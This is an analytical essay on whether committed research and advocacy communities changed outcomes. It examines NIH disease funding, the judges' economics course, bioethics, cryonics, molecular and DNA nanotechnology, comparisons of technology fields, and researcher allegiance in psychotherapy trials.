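*Does Targeted, Disease-Specific Public Research Funding Influence Pharmaceutical Innovation?* (2012), by the economist Margaret Blume-Kohout, compares research grants for each disease with the number of drugs for that disease that entered human trials in later years. The grants came from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research, between 1975 and 2006.

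A sustained 10% increase in NIH funding for a disease led to about 4.5% more drugs entering phase I, the first and smallest stage of human testing, after a delay of up to 12 years. If the same relationship held for larger changes, doubling the funding would lead to about 37% more drugs entering phase I (2 to the power of 0.45 is 1.37). But there was no evidence of more drugs entering phase III, the large and expensive trials that usually decide whether a drug gets approved.

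This gap has several possible explanations. The extra drugs might be worse on average, if researchers had already tried the best ideas. Companies might choose which drugs to take into phase III mainly by expected sales, which NIH grants don't change. Or there might have been a real effect too small to detect, because far fewer drugs reach phase III. The first explanation should worry patient groups most, since it would mean the money had funded more attempts without producing more successes. The study can't show which explanation is right, or fully rule out that NIH and drug companies were both responding to the same scientific advances.

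Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2019) address that last problem better in *Public R&D Investments and Private-Sector Patenting*, using something close to a natural experiment. At NIH, committees organised by scientific subject score grant applications, and separate institutes, mostly organised by disease, fund them. NIH converts each committee's scores into rankings so that institutes can compare applications from different committees. Whether an institute funds an application near its cutoff therefore depends partly on which other applications the same committee judged. As a result, some combinations of disease and scientific subject receive extra money for reasons that have little to do with how promising they are.

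They used these windfalls to estimate the effect of funding, tracing links from grants to published papers and from papers to company patents. An additional $10 million led to between two and three more patents by drug and biotechnology companies. About half of these patents were for diseases other than the one NIH had awarded the money for.

Of the three, this is the strongest evidence that research money causes something useful. But most patented compounds never reach patients. The windfalls also went to applications near the cutoff, so the estimate may not apply to a large new programme or to a disease that few scientists study. The spread of benefits to other diseases is good for patients in general, but it weakens the case for lobbying for one disease. A family foundation that wins $10 million for its own disease may get only about one relevant patent, though it will also benefit from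 money that other groups have won.

Together, Best's figure and this one suggest that $400,000 of lobbying might bring in $10 million and two or three patents. But the first step of the calculation relies on a correlation that may not be causal, and a patent is still far from a treatment.

The Cystic Fibrosis Foundation avoided much of this chain by paying a company directly for a particular search. It could do so because a cell test existed for the fault that needed repairing. A Huntington's group with the same $40 million in 2000 could have bought the same machines, but there was no test that could reliably identify which chemicals were likely to help patients.

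## How law and economics and bioethics changed institutions

Advocates of law and economics, like bioethicists, wanted to change how other people made decisions. Their whole task was therefore persuasion, whereas the Huntington's families needed a drug, which persuasion could not have given them. The advocates of law and economics wanted lawyers and judges to reason more like economists, and the bioethicists wanted doctors to face moral questions that most of them saw as a distraction from treating patients.

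When a movement wants judges to think differently, persuading them is itself the target outcome, whereas rocket societies and patient groups persuaded people only as a means to another outcome.

Both movements got much of what they wanted, but people still disagree about whether the changes improved American law and medicine.

### How law and economics spread

Law and economics applies economic reasoning to legal rules and judges them mainly by their efficiency. On its account of negligence, for example, people are careless if they skip a precaution when

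cost of precaution < probability of loss × size of loss.

If a $1,000 railing would prevent a 1% chance of a $200,000 injury, leaving it out is negligent, because the expected loss of $2,000 is more than the price of the railing. Similarly, the penalty for a crime multiplied by the chance of getting caught should exceed what the criminal stands to gain, so crimes that the police rarely detect call for heavier penalties.

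The standard history of law and economics is Steven Teles's *The Rise of the Conservative Legal Movement* (2008). Muehlhauser (2017) summarises it in *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and calls it perhaps the most impressive of the more than 50 histories he read or skimmed. Teles begins at the University of Chicago in the 1940s and 1950s. Aaron Director, one of the field's founders, came there with Volker Fund money that the free-market economist Friedrich Hayek had arranged.

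Early law and economics scholars found plenty of easy problems. Douglas Baird, later dean of Chicago's law school, recalled getting tenure for pointing out that in bankruptcy a dollar today is worth more than a dollar tomorrow. He also remembered articles that a major law review accepted four days after he had the idea. In Cotton-Barratt's terms, the field was full of problems with very low thresholds, and hardly anyone had worked on them.

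Teles credits much of the early growth of law and economics to the legal scholar Henry Manne. Manne ran economics seminars for law professors, and in 1974 he founded the first law-and-economics centre, which moved from Miami to Emory and then to George Mason University. He also set up fellowships that paid for economists to take law degrees, and 16 of the 33 fellows became academics. He was a very good fundraiser. He once asked eleven major corporations for $10,000 each, with a pitch that relied heavily on antitrust law. Ten paid within a few weeks, and the eleventh a few weeks later.

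The John M. Olin Foundation learned about law and economics from Manne and became the field's largest funder. From the early 1980s it paid for programmes at elite law schools. Once Chicago, Yale and Harvard had programmes, other schools felt pressure to keep up, and eight more started them between 1986 and 1989. Olin and other conservative foundations gave the field at least $4.45 million from 1985 to 1989, much less than the $40 million that the Cystic Fibrosis Foundation committed to Aurora. Teles concludes that the field moved rapidly "from insurgency to hegemony" within legal academia.

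Other parts of the conservative legal movement did much worse at first. The earliest conservative public-interest law firms each served a region and depended on local businessmen, who tended to drop their free-market principles when state intervention helped their own companies. In 1980 Michael Horowitz criticised these firms in a report for the Scaife Foundation, and conservative donors gradually moved their money elsewhere. Two firms founded around 1990 followed his approach and won important cases in the Supreme Court. The people in the first firms, like the German rocket engineers, had relied on sponsors who wanted something else. Nothing in this history suggests that they cared less about the cause than their successors did.

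### The course for federal judges

In 1976 Manne opened an economics course to all federal judges. It lasted two to three weeks, usually at a beachside hotel, with expenses paid and families welcome. But a *New York Times* reporter found 19 judges in class six days a week, from nine in the morning until as late as ten at night. By 1990, 40% of federal judges had attended, including Ruth Bader Ginsburg and Clarence Thomas.

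The lecturers included free-market economists such as Milton Friedman and liberals such as Paul Samuelson. The balance was partly for show. George Priest, who taught regularly on the course, said that Manne gave the liberals safe subjects, and a former director recalled that Samuelson usually talked about personal investments.

Corporations paid for much of this, and in 1980 the *Washington Post* pointed out that the 105 corporate donors nearly always had a case before some federal judge. To avoid accusations that he was recruiting judges for particular donors, Manne admitted applicants in the order they applied. Three economists later used that rule to measure the course's effects.

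In *Ideas Have Consequences*, Ash, Chen and Naidu (2026) studied the effects of the course, which trained almost half of all federal judges between 1976 and 1999. They matched attendance records with about 200,000 published federal appeals court decisions from 1970 to 2005 and about a million criminal sentences that trial judges imposed between 1992 and 2003. Their October 2024 manuscript gives the full results.

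Simply comparing judges who attended with judges who didn't would mislead, because judges who already liked economics may have been more likely to go. The economists therefore left out those who never attended and looked at how each attending judge changed. Their basic model is

outcome = judge's usual level + court's level that year + γ × (1 after attending, 0 before),

where γ is the effect of the course. Suppose that a judge sends 40% of convicted defendants to prison before the course and 48% afterwards. Over the same years, colleagues on the same court who attended at some other time go from 42% to 44%. The judge has changed by 8 points and the colleagues by 2, so the estimated effect is 6 points.

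This comparison is fair only if a judge's cases and the timing of attendance were unrelated to changes in that judge's opinions. Courts assign most cases to judges at random. The year in which a judge attended also depended partly on chance, because from 1977 until the late 1980s more judges applied than the course could hold, and late applicants had to wait for another session.

### What changed after the course

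These are the main short-run estimates, covering about five or six years after attendance, with ranges calculated from their standard errors.

| Outcome | Change after the course | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Economics language in appeal opinions | +0.36 standard deviations | 0.10 to 0.61 |
| Votes against labour and environmental agencies | +16 percentage points | 3 to 29 |
| Prison for a convicted defendant | +6 percentage points | 1 to 12 |

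A program measured economics language by scoring how close the words in each opinion were to terms such as "externality", "transaction costs" and "deterrence". The agencies were mainly the National Labor Relations Board, the Department of Labor and the Environmental Protection Agency, whose rules the movement had often criticised. Prison sentences also seem to have become about 20% longer, but that estimate is less reliable.

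Several checks support these results. Republican appointees were somewhat more likely to attend at some point, but party didn't predict which year a judge attended. The results for language and agency votes hold in a sample limited to the years before 1987, when the queue was longest. Judges did not hear more economics cases after the course, and their opinions did not become more like law journal articles in general. In a smaller set of decisions that other researchers had coded by hand, judges voted more conservatively after the course in labour and regulation cases, with no clear change in other cases.

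For drug crimes, the increase in prison sentences was 5 points and not statistically significant, compared with 8 points for other crimes. Ash and colleagues suggest that this difference reflects the influence of lecturers such as Friedman, who wanted to legalise drugs. But both estimates are so imprecise that the difference could easily be chance.

### Doubts about the estimates

The result for the agencies is the largest and has the most problems. The Intercept (2018), reporting on an early draft, quoted its claim of a "sharp and sudden increase" in votes against the agencies. In the later manuscript, the attending judges had already been moving in that direction for three years before the course. Some of them may have signed up because their views were changing. The earlier trend disappears under several reasonable adjustments, such as allowing each judge a separate trend, but the effect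 remains. Ash and colleagues still say they can't rule out this kind of selection.

The estimated effect on agency votes also depends on how they weight the votes. Their main estimate gives each year of a judge's work equal weight, however many cases the judge decided that year. If every vote counts equally, the effect is about −1 point, indistinguishable from zero. They explain this partly by the larger caseloads of later years, when the course seems to have mattered less. That may be right, but the outcome for a company or a union in court depends on votes, so counting every vote equally is arguably the better way to judge how much the course changed the law.

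The size of the effect is also hard to believe. In the manuscript's summary statistics, judges voted against these agencies 87% of the time on average, so a judge who started at that rate and rose by 16 points would end up above 100%. The effect is still possible, because the estimate is relative to colleagues, who may have moved the other way, but its direction is safer to rely on than its size.

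When Ash and colleagues add the judges who never attended, the effect on economics language disappears, but the effects on agency votes and prison sentences remain. They consider this a worse comparison because the judges who never attended were picking up economics faster from other sources.

The sentencing result holds up better, since it doesn't depend on the weighting either. But its range comes close to zero, and Ash and colleagues can't exclude an uneven trend before the course. The result is also strange because the course covered little criminal law. Economic reasoning could have pushed judges towards more deterrence or towards more concern about the cost of prisons, and the economists had made no firm prediction.

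The 2024 manuscript does not support some of the bolder earlier claims. In the 2017 draft, Ash and colleagues reported that the training predicted decisions better than a judge's political party did, and that judges picked up economics language from colleagues who had attended. The 2024 manuscript finds little evidence of such spillovers. A later working paper by Ash and colleagues still reported that judges became more lenient in antitrust cases. The manuscript has only about 100 antitrust cases in the relevant years and finds mostly null effects, although Manne had stressed antitrust to his corporate donors.

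The manuscript also suggests that the course could account for 10% of the rise in judicial conservatism between the mid-1970s and the early 2000s. It multiplies a 5-point effect on conservative votes in economics cases by the 40% of appeals judges who attended, which gives 2 points of a 20-point rise. But the 5-point effect has a standard error of 7 points, so the true share could be zero or more than a third.

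Commentators have interpreted the results in line with their politics. An economist argued in Econlib that the course helped judges improve their rulings, and disclosed that he had attended another programme run by the same centre. The In These Times article *This Little-Known Libertarian Training School Is Making Federal Judges More Conservative* presented the same findings as a huge return on conservative donors' money, at the expense of workers and the environment. The study can't settle whether the rulings improved, because a vote against an agency may be right or wrong. The evidence on quality is only suggestive. Other judges did not cite a judge's opinions more often after that judge took the course, though earlier research had found that judges with such training faced fewer appeals in antitrust cases.

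### Money, access and commitment

Even with these doubts, this evidence is much better than the evidence for the rocket societies or the atomic scientists. Historians have to imagine what would have happened without those groups. Hundreds of judges, by contrast, took the same course in different years, and colleagues hearing similar cases show roughly what those judges would have done without it. This is close to a natural experiment, which research communities almost never provide. An organised intellectual movement very probably changed how some federal judges did their work.

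The study covers only one programme, so the long-run effect of the whole movement could be larger or smaller. Economics also reached judges through law schools, books and clerks. Antonin Scalia never took the course, but he relied on economic reasoning as an appeals judge in a case about car safety standards. The course's effect on judges' language was strongest in the early years, when these ideas were new to most of them, and does not show up over the long run. The course may mostly have sped up a change in language that would have happened anyway.

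It is even harder to attribute the effect to the organisers' commitment. The study compares judges who had taken the course with judges who hadn't yet taken it, and has no comparison course run by competent people without that commitment. A university or a trade association with the same budget, hotel and lecturers might have had the same effect on the judges. Some of the lecturers weren't strong advocates for the cause, and judges came because the course was interesting and, presumably, because it was free and near a beach.

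Afterwards the centre sent the judges material and invited them to other events, which may account for some of the effect. Republican appointees who had attended were also more likely to join the Federalist Society, a network of conservative lawyers, and the society's influence is hard to separate from that of the lectures.

If commitment mattered, it was probably at the start. In 1976, someone had to believe that federal judges would give up weeks of their time to study price theory, and then persuade companies to pay for it. Manne had no relationships with federal judges. He had spent years on similar projects, not all of which worked, and few people with weaker convictions would likely have kept going. This is a reasonable inference from his biography, but the court data provide no evidence for or against it.

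### How bioethicists took over medical ethics

Until the 1960s American doctors were the accepted authorities on medical ethics, which they largely understood as doing competent work for the good of the patient. Heart transplants and other new techniques then raised questions that this approach didn't answer. So did scandals such as the Tuskegee study, in which researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated. Most doctors did not want to spend time on these questions, and theologians and philosophers began to work on them full-time.

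Robert Baker, whose history of the field Muehlhauser quotes at length, blames the American Medical Association for leaving each doctor to interpret professional standards individually from 1903 until the 1970s. As a result, it had no authoritative positions to offer when courts and officials sought them. Baker contrasts this with European countries, which had the same new technologies but whose medical societies had kept their authority over ethics. Dutch doctors negotiated rules on euthanasia directly with the legal authorities, and Britain's health service quietly limited dialysis for older patients. Bioethicists had no major part in either case.

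That comparison makes neglect by doctors a more convincing cause than new technology alone. But it covers only a few countries, which also differed from the United States in how they paid for health care and how often people went to court.

American bioethicists soon had their own institutions. The Hastings Center opened in 1969 with support from the Rockefeller Foundation, and the Kennedy Foundation paid for an institute at Georgetown University in 1971. Within three years the Georgetown institute had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students. Its early staff wrote much of the Belmont Report, an influential statement on the ethics of research with human subjects, and the textbook *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*.

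The textbook appeared as medical schools were starting to require ethics courses. None of the 94 medical schools that replied to a 1972 survey required a course in medical ethics, but by 1984, 84% of schools did. Doctors had written no suitable textbooks, so teachers used the one by the bioethicists. Hospitals changed even faster. A 1983 survey of more than 400 larger hospitals found ethics committees in 4.3%. A presidential commission then recommended such committees and published a model law for setting them up, and by 1985 about 60% of hospitals had one.

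Muehlhauser estimates that funders spent $10–20 million on bioethics from the late 1960s through the 1970s, and thinks they probably played a major part in transforming medical ethics. He thinks they did most of the obvious things, such as paying for centres, fellowships and workshops, and were lucky that these achieved so much. His impression is that the field would have grown much more slowly without this money, but he says this is hard to know. He also warns that his whole account might be substantially wrong because it rests on a few histories that he read or skimmed.

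Courts and commissions would have sought advice on transplants and research on human subjects even if foundations had not funded bioethics. Without bioethicists, they might have turned to lawyers or pushed the medical association to take positions. The movement therefore probably affected the content of medicine's outside rules more than whether medicine got such rules at all. Early bioethicists were more cautious about new treatments than doctors, and they taught a generation of medical students to think in terms of principles such as patient autonomy. Many bioethicists today hold quite different views from the founders, but the early laws and court decisions still have a large influence.

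### Gaps and wealthy backers

Both movements did work that the established professions had left undone. American doctors had stopped making authoritative statements about ethics, and law professors had barely applied economics to most of their subjects. The European comparison suggests that such work is much harder when the established profession is still doing it. In the slowest-growing fields Muehlhauser studied, by contrast, advocates antagonised established scientists in neighbouring disciplines. However, he chose his cases partly because good histories of them existed, and histories are less likely to be written of movements that tried to fill a gap and failed.

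A gap that makes a movement more likely to succeed also reduces the credit the movement deserves, because other people can see the same gap. This applies more to bioethics, where officials were looking for advice, than to the judges' course, which few people seem to have asked for before Manne offered it.

Wealthy backers also help when a movement's ideas suit them. Neoliberalism, the revival of free-market ideas that began in the 1930s, shaped the governments of Thatcher and Reagan. Muehlhauser thinks the biggest reason for its success may be that its policies benefited large companies and rich people, who could afford to promote them. Its supporters often credit Hayek's patient strategy of cultivating academics and intellectuals, but Muehlhauser doubts that the same strategy would work as well for a movement without such backers.

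Law and economics had some of the same supporters. Companies that expected to face antitrust suits had an interest in judges who were sceptical of such suits, which may explain why all eleven companies Manne wrote to sent him a cheque. If he had never written, some of that money might have gone to another organiser with similar ideas.

Bioethics shows that a movement can succeed without backers who stand to profit. The Rockefeller and Kennedy foundations had little to gain financially, although the field was also cheap to start. American environmentalism is a harder test because it often obstructed large companies and relied much more on small donors and local volunteers. It still won a remarkable series of laws in the 1960s and 1970s. But the main environmental organisations had almost no part in passing the National Environmental Policy Act, which became one of their most useful legal tools.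 A senator devised it in 1968, and they noticed only later that it would let them sue federal agencies that failed to study the environmental effects of their projects.

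## Molecular nanotechnology and cryonics: two fields that stayed small

Bioethicists entered an area that doctors had left empty, but supporters of cryonics and molecular nanotechnology entered areas where other scientists were already working, and made large claims before they had much to show. Neither community has come near its target outcome, after about 60 years of trying in cryonics and 40 in molecular nanotechnology.

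### What each community wanted

Robert Ettinger, a physics teacher in Michigan, made the case for cryonics in *The Prospect of Immortality* (1964). Future doctors may be able to cure whatever kills people today, he argued, so it makes sense to freeze the dead until then. Revival is the target outcome, and a person's chance of it is roughly

P(the brain keeps enough) × P(storage lasts) × P(later people can and do revive them),

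where each probability assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. If these were 25%, 50% and 20%, to pick numbers for illustration, the chance of revival would be 2.5%. That is small, but all of it would be a counterfactual effect of the cryonics community, because hardly anyone else would store the body.

Molecular nanotechnology comes from the engineer Eric Drexler, whose book *Engines of Creation* (1986) described "assemblers", machines about the size of large molecules. An assembler would build an object a few atoms at a time by holding reactive molecules in exactly the right position to bond. In a passage that Muehlhauser quotes, Drexler wrote that such machines could "build almost anything that the laws of nature allow to exist". They could also copy themselves, which would make their products very cheap. Drexler expected similar machines to repair frozen cells, so the last factor in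 the cryonicists' formula might depend on his field.

### Decades of slow growth

The Cryonics Society of California froze its first client, the psychology professor James Bedford, in 1967. Early cryonics groups had little money and relied on relatives to pay for refrigeration, but according to Asterisk's *Brain Freeze*, families usually stopped paying after a year or two. The California society collapsed and its clients thawed, except for Bedford, who is still in storage.

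In 2017 Muehlhauser estimated that about 250 people had been preserved since the 1960s. The largest provider, Alcor, had 189 at the end of 2021. By 2026 it reported more than 260, according to EBSCO. Other organisations together store at least as many, so the world total is probably above 500. By comparison, about three million people die every year in the United States alone.

Alcor's recent increase in cryopreservations mostly reflects old recruitment, since people tend to join long before they die. Alcor had 1,397 living members at the end of 2021 and, by its own count, 1,384 in mid-2022. EBSCO says membership has since started growing again.

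The researchers Ben Snodin and Megan Kinniment, who compared the histories of ten technology fields, judged that molecular nanotechnology had received at least $1 million a year (in 1990 dollars) for a decade or more from funders who accepted a high risk of failure. By comparison, the US government has spent more than $40 billion since 2001 on other kinds of nanotechnology. Molecular nanotechnology still had no prototype by 2020, even though Snodin and Kinniment count any device that performs some part of the intended function, however badly.

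The advocates' predictions have done poorly. Ettinger told readers in 1964 that most people then alive had a good chance of physical life after death. Most of them have since died, and only a few hundred are in storage. In December 2003, the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted in *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly* (Kurzweil, 2003) that molecular assembly would provide tools to fight poverty, clean up the environment and overcome disease by the 2020s. More than halfway through that decade, no such assemblers exist. In the 1990s the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, offered $250,000 for a working robot arm and a simple calculating device, each small enough to fit in a cube 100 nanometres wide. More than 25 years later, nobody had claimed the money.

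### Muehlhauser's three suggested causes

Muehlhauser found these fields while looking for cases that resembled research on the risks of advanced AI as it stood in 2016. He studied both much less thoroughly than bioethics and warns that his accounts of them are more likely to be mistaken.

He noticed that the two fields shared three features that might have stunted their growth. Early advocates wrote for the general public before they had done much technical work, and the press coverage annoyed scientists in neighbouring fields, some of whom wrongly suspected the coverage had brought in a lot of money. The advocates were also dismissive of those neighbouring fields, where they might otherwise have found recruits and funding. Finally, and perhaps as a result, established scientists organised to keep them out.

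### The cryobiologists and the cryonicists

Cryobiologists study living things at low temperatures, and cryonicists needed their skills. Most of Muehlhauser's account of the quarrel comes from *Cold War*, by the cryonicist Mike Darwin (1991), so the two accounts are not independent. Darwin warns readers that he is writing as one of the war's "generals".

By his account, relations began well. In July 1968 Arthur Rowe, who later became one of the sternest critics of cryonics, gave advice by telephone on how to freeze the New York society's first client. Another cryobiologist, Armand Karow, took the society's money for research on freezing rat hearts and wrote a column for its newsletter. As late as March 1969, at least five cryobiologists sat on the cryonics societies' scientific advisory council. Within about a year, colleagues had pressed all of them to resign. Karow believed he had lost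 a place on the editorial board of the field's main journal because of his association with cryonics.

Cryobiologists then took tougher measures. In the late 1970s the president of the Society for Cryobiology reportedly threatened a manufacturer with a boycott unless it stopped selling storage vessels to cryonicists, who then had no reliable commercial supplier for nearly a decade. In April 1980 the cryobiologist Maxim Persidsky wrote to California's funeral regulators, asking them to investigate cryonics organisations and stop their activities. In 1982 the Society adopted a bylaw that let its governors refuse or expel anyone who promoted freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them. Cryonics (1983), the cryonicists' newsletter, conceded that the Society's members had voted heavily against them.

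The evidence for these episodes varies in quality. Darwin heard about the boycott from a manager at the manufacturer, who wanted to stay anonymous. A cryonicist obtained Persidsky's letter through a freedom of information request. A blogger who compiled *Society for Cryobiology statements on cryonics* (2010) could find the texts only on Alcor's website. But the rule does appear in the Society for Cryobiology's *Bylaws* (1995), so the evidence for it does not depend on the cryonicists' word.

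The order of events fits Muehlhauser's explanation only loosely. Ettinger's popular book came out five years before the cryobiologists turned hostile, and several had read it and stayed friendly. The bylaw and Persidsky's letter came after 1979, when the thawed bodies in California became a public scandal. The scandal gave scientists a better reason to avoid cryonics than irritation at press coverage. Cryonics had also grown slowly when relations were good, since the New York society did not freeze anyone until 1968.

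Darwin asks why researchers welcomed money from people with spinal injuries, whose hope of walking again contradicted medical opinion, but not from cryonicists. One difference is that the spinal injury groups only paid for research, while cryonicists also sold a service that relied on research nobody had yet done. Like the spinal injury groups, the Cystic Fibrosis Foundation did not charge families for a cure that did not yet exist.

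### Drexler, Smalley and the federal programme

Drexler also addressed the public first, publishing *Engines of Creation* six years before *Nanosystems*, the technical book that detailed his designs. His best-known critic was Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist at Rice University, who argued in *Scientific American* in 2001 that assemblers were impossible.

Smalley argued that a chemical reaction involves many atoms at once, all affecting one another. To control a reaction completely, a machine would need a tiny finger for each of those atoms, and there isn't room for that many. The fingers would also stick to whatever they were holding. Drexler replied that he had never proposed separate fingers for each atom, and that enzymes, and the ribosomes that build proteins in cells, already bring molecules together precisely without fingers.

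Drexler and Smalley continued the argument in *Chemical & Engineering News*, in an exchange introduced by Baum (2003) in *Nanotechnology*. According to the Foresight Institute, which took Drexler's side, Smalley now accepted that an assembler could do precise chemistry with something like enzymes. But he objected that enzymes work in water and so can't make materials such as steel or silicon crystals. Drexler answered that his machines would work without water, by pressing reactive molecules together mechanically. They could not settle this by argument, because nobody had built such a machine or shown experimentally which step would fail. Each also accused the other of endangering public support for nanotechnology, which by then included a great deal of money.

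The main source of that money in America was the National Nanotechnology Initiative, a federal programme that started in 2001. President Bush signed a law making it permanent two days after the exchange appeared. The programme funded work in chemistry and materials science but not on assemblers. KurzweilAI's *Drexler vs. Smalley on molecular assembly* (2003) reported Drexler's complaint that the policy was hampering discussion. According to The New Atlantis, politicians who talked about nanotechnology's industrial potential were picturing Drexler's machines, while the industry was offering stain-resistant trousers. His ideas may therefore have helped raise money for other people's work.

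The New Atlantis also claimed that nobody had sustained a scientific case against Drexler since he published his designs. Even if true, this is weak evidence that the designs would work, because it is hard to refute a design for a machine that nobody knows how to start building.

### Whether the ideas were the problem

Muehlhauser acknowledges that the doubtful feasibility of both fields' central claims might fully explain their slow growth. He says he is very uncertain whether his three causes made much difference.

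The two explanations are hard to separate because one can cause the other. Scientists are most likely to exclude people whose claims they think are false, so exclusion is some evidence that the claims are false or premature, but not strong evidence, because experts can dismiss an idea without checking it. Persidsky told the regulators that enzymes released soon after death would digest the body's cells. Darwin cites a 1972 experiment on liver cells in which most of the sacs that hold these enzymes were still intact four hours after a lethal dose of poison. Persidsky seems to have been wrong about that, but his letter also said that freezing does irreparable damage, and the experiment has no bearing on freezing.

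Better evidence comes from cryobiologists, whom nobody excluded and who have still struggled with the easier parts of the task. They have wanted to store organs for transplant since the 1960s, and hospitals would pay for it. In 2023 a team at the University of Minnesota transplanted rat kidneys that had been stored for up to 100 days at about −150 °C. Surgeons still can't routinely do the same with a human kidney, let alone a brain. This suggests that cryonics would have been very difficult even if its supporters had not been excluded. Cryonicists helped this research a little by donating to the company 21st Century Medicine, whose scientists reported in 2009 that a rabbit had lived on a single kidney that they had cooled to below −120 °C and rewarmed.

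Growth after the exclusion ends would also be informative. The Society for Cryobiology removed its bylaw in December 2017, but in the statement that replaced it, the society still treats cryonics as speculation rather than science. Alcor's membership was flat in 2021–22, so there is no sign of a rapid recovery, but the field's reputation formed over 50 years and could easily persist without the rule.

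Doctors may be less hostile than cryobiologists were. The Cryonics Society, which promotes the practice, describes a survey in which about 28% of physicians found it somewhat or very plausible that preservation could allow some form of revival. Their median estimate of the chance that it could keep enough of what underlies memory and personality was 25.5%. The society calls this a growing medical consensus, but most of the doctors did not find revival plausible.

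The equivalent test for molecular nanotechnology would be to fund several good experimental groups to attempt it. In 2006, a US National Research Council committee concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict what molecular manufacturing systems would achieve, and it recommended funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations. If well-funded chemists worked for ten years and could not build even a small three-dimensional object by positioning molecules, exclusion would look like a minor reason the field stayed small. Without such an attempt, effort in the field may still be below the minimum that could plausibly be enough, as in Cotton-Barratt's example of travel to other stars.

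### DNA nanotechnology

At almost the same time as Drexler, Nadrian Seeman, a chemist who studied crystals, began a more modest project to build with molecules, and he published its founding paper in 1982. In DNA, the base A pairs with T and C pairs with G, so a strand sticks firmly only to another with a matching sequence. Seeman saw that he could design short strands that would join at branching corners, and that the corners could link into a framework. He wanted the frameworks to hold proteins in regular rows so that X-rays would reveal the proteins' shapes.

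For about 20 years he worked nearly alone. Snodin and Kinniment's *Micro Summaries on How Each Field Became Self-Sustaining* describes him as gradually discovering techniques and making impressive things with no practical use, such as a cube with edges of DNA. Better tools for making and examining DNA structures then drew in other groups. In 2006 Paul Rothemund of Caltech introduced DNA origami, in which about 200 short strands fold one long strand into a chosen shape. Each short strand binds to two distant parts of the long one and pulls them together. A researcher mixes the strands, heats them and lets them cool, and billions of copies of the shape assemble themselves.

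Snodin and Kinniment date the field's independence to 2001, when several groups were active and the National Nanotechnology Initiative was beginning. They credit origami with attracting new groups, but origami came five years later, so it can explain only the field's later growth. The initiative, which is also part of their explanation, seems to have helped Seeman's field while leaving Drexler's assemblers aside. Seeman was also known in Drexler's circle. The Foresight Institute gave him a prize in 1995, and this doesn't seem to have hurt his standing with chemists.

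Seeman's persistence probably made the field develop some years sooner, since he had techniques ready when the tools improved. But the tools would have improved without him, and other chemists might then have had the same idea. Krauss (2025), in *New scientific fields are triggered by powerful new methods*, traces more than 350 fields to the methods and tools that made them possible. That supports giving the tools much of the credit, although a study of existing fields can't show how often new tools appeared and no field followed.

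Seeman could work in a laboratory and publish small results for other scientists because he had chosen a problem with small steps. Cells had already evolved a molecule that assembles itself, so he only needed to design the sequences. Drexler could not simply have followed his example, because his machines had no comparable first experiment that one laboratory could afford. Seeman's original goal also proved harder than building the field, and DNA frameworks had not become a routine way to find the shapes of proteins when he died in 2021.

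### Ten technology fields compared

Snodin and Kinniment studied how academic fields that aim at a technology become self-sustaining, by which they mean able to attract money and people without depending on a particular small group. For each of their ten fields, they recorded which of 29 factors were present each year, such as a prestigious advocate, a network of at least five researchers or a working prototype. They also judged when each field began and when it became self-sustaining.

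Eight of the ten fields in the sample reached their goals, after a median of 18 years. Genetic circuit design was the fastest, at five years, while lab-grown meat took 63. Molecular nanotechnology and a programme to reverse ageing by repairing the damage it causes had not reached their goals after 31 and 40 years, respectively. That doesn't prove they will fail, since lab-grown meat took longer. The sample did not include cryonics.

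Fields with fewer than about 13 of the factors were almost never self-sustaining, while those with 19 or more nearly always were. Molecular nanotechnology and cryonics shared many factors with the successful fields, including funding that tolerated risk. The only clear differences were that neither had a prototype and both faced opposition from mainstream scientists. All eight successful fields built their first prototype after they began and before they became self-sustaining. The successful fields often lacked public appeal or a famous advocate, so the early popular books were probably unnecessary, even if they did no harm.

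This result fits Muehlhauser's explanation and the alternative equally well. Opposition might have kept both fields from getting the people who could build a prototype, or the lack of a prototype might have shown scientists that the goal was out of reach. Two failures with the same two features can't show which explanation is right. Snodin also suspects that he and Kinniment picked unusually ambitious failures because they knew of them through futurist circles. The same person usually judged both the factors and the date when a field became self-sustaining, which could make the factors and the date look more closely related than they are.

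RNA vaccines offer some evidence that a technical result can end a field's neglect. Work on them stalled in the mid-1990s after they caused dangerous side effects in animals, and funders came to see the field as a dead end. Two scientists kept working on the problem for about a decade and found a way around it in 2005, after which companies became interested. Their commitment probably mattered a great deal, but it did so because the problem was one that two people could solve.

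Not all of the eight successes achieved their target outcomes. Snodin and Kinniment count fusion power as self-sustaining from 1955, because governments that thought they were in a race had begun funding it. No fusion power station has yet supplied electricity to a grid.

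## How researchers' commitments affect their results: psychotherapy trials

Anyone can check the predictions of cryonics and nanotechnology advocates by waiting until the predicted date. A community's claims are harder to check when its own members run the experiments that measure success, as psychotherapy researchers do. These researchers want patients to recover, but many have also spent years developing, teaching or practising one kind of therapy. If that attachment affects their trials, a therapy can look more effective in published results without helping any more patients recover.

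Researcher allegiance is a researcher's prior belief in, or attachment to, one of the treatments being compared. It is a particular worry in psychotherapy because therapists always know which therapy they are giving, whereas a doctor in a drug trial need not know which pill is the placebo.

### How to measure allegiance

Researchers seldom declare their allegiances. In *Disclosure of researcher allegiance in meta-analyses and randomised controlled trials of psychotherapy*, Dragioti, Dimoliatis and Evangelou (2015) judged that 793 of 1,198 trials had an author with an allegiance, but only 25 trials disclosed one.

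Other people therefore have to infer a researcher's attachment to a therapy. In the usual method, reprint analysis, raters look for signs of it in a paper's introduction and methods. For example, an author may have invented one of the therapies, trained or supervised the therapists who gave it, or argued for it in earlier work. In *The Researcher's Own Therapy Allegiances*, Luborsky, Diguer and colleagues (1999) also asked the researchers themselves and colleagues who knew them well. The two groups' answers agreed only moderately, so at least one of these measures must be fairly rough.

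### How strongly allegiance predicts results

Luborsky and his colleagues examined 29 studies that compared one therapy with another. Together, their three measures of allegiance explained 69% of the variance in outcomes across studies. Leichsenring, Abbass and colleagues (2016) still cited this figure 17 years later.

The estimate is probably much too high, because three measures fitted to only 29 results will pick up some chance patterns. The ratings of researchers' commitment also came after the trials, and researchers whose therapy had won may have become more devoted to it or only seemed so.

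*Researcher allegiance in psychotherapy outcome research* (Munder, Brütsch and colleagues, 2013) pooled 30 meta-analyses, each combining the results of many trials. The average correlation between researchers' allegiance and outcome was 0.262, so allegiance explained about 7% of the variance in outcomes (0.262 squared).

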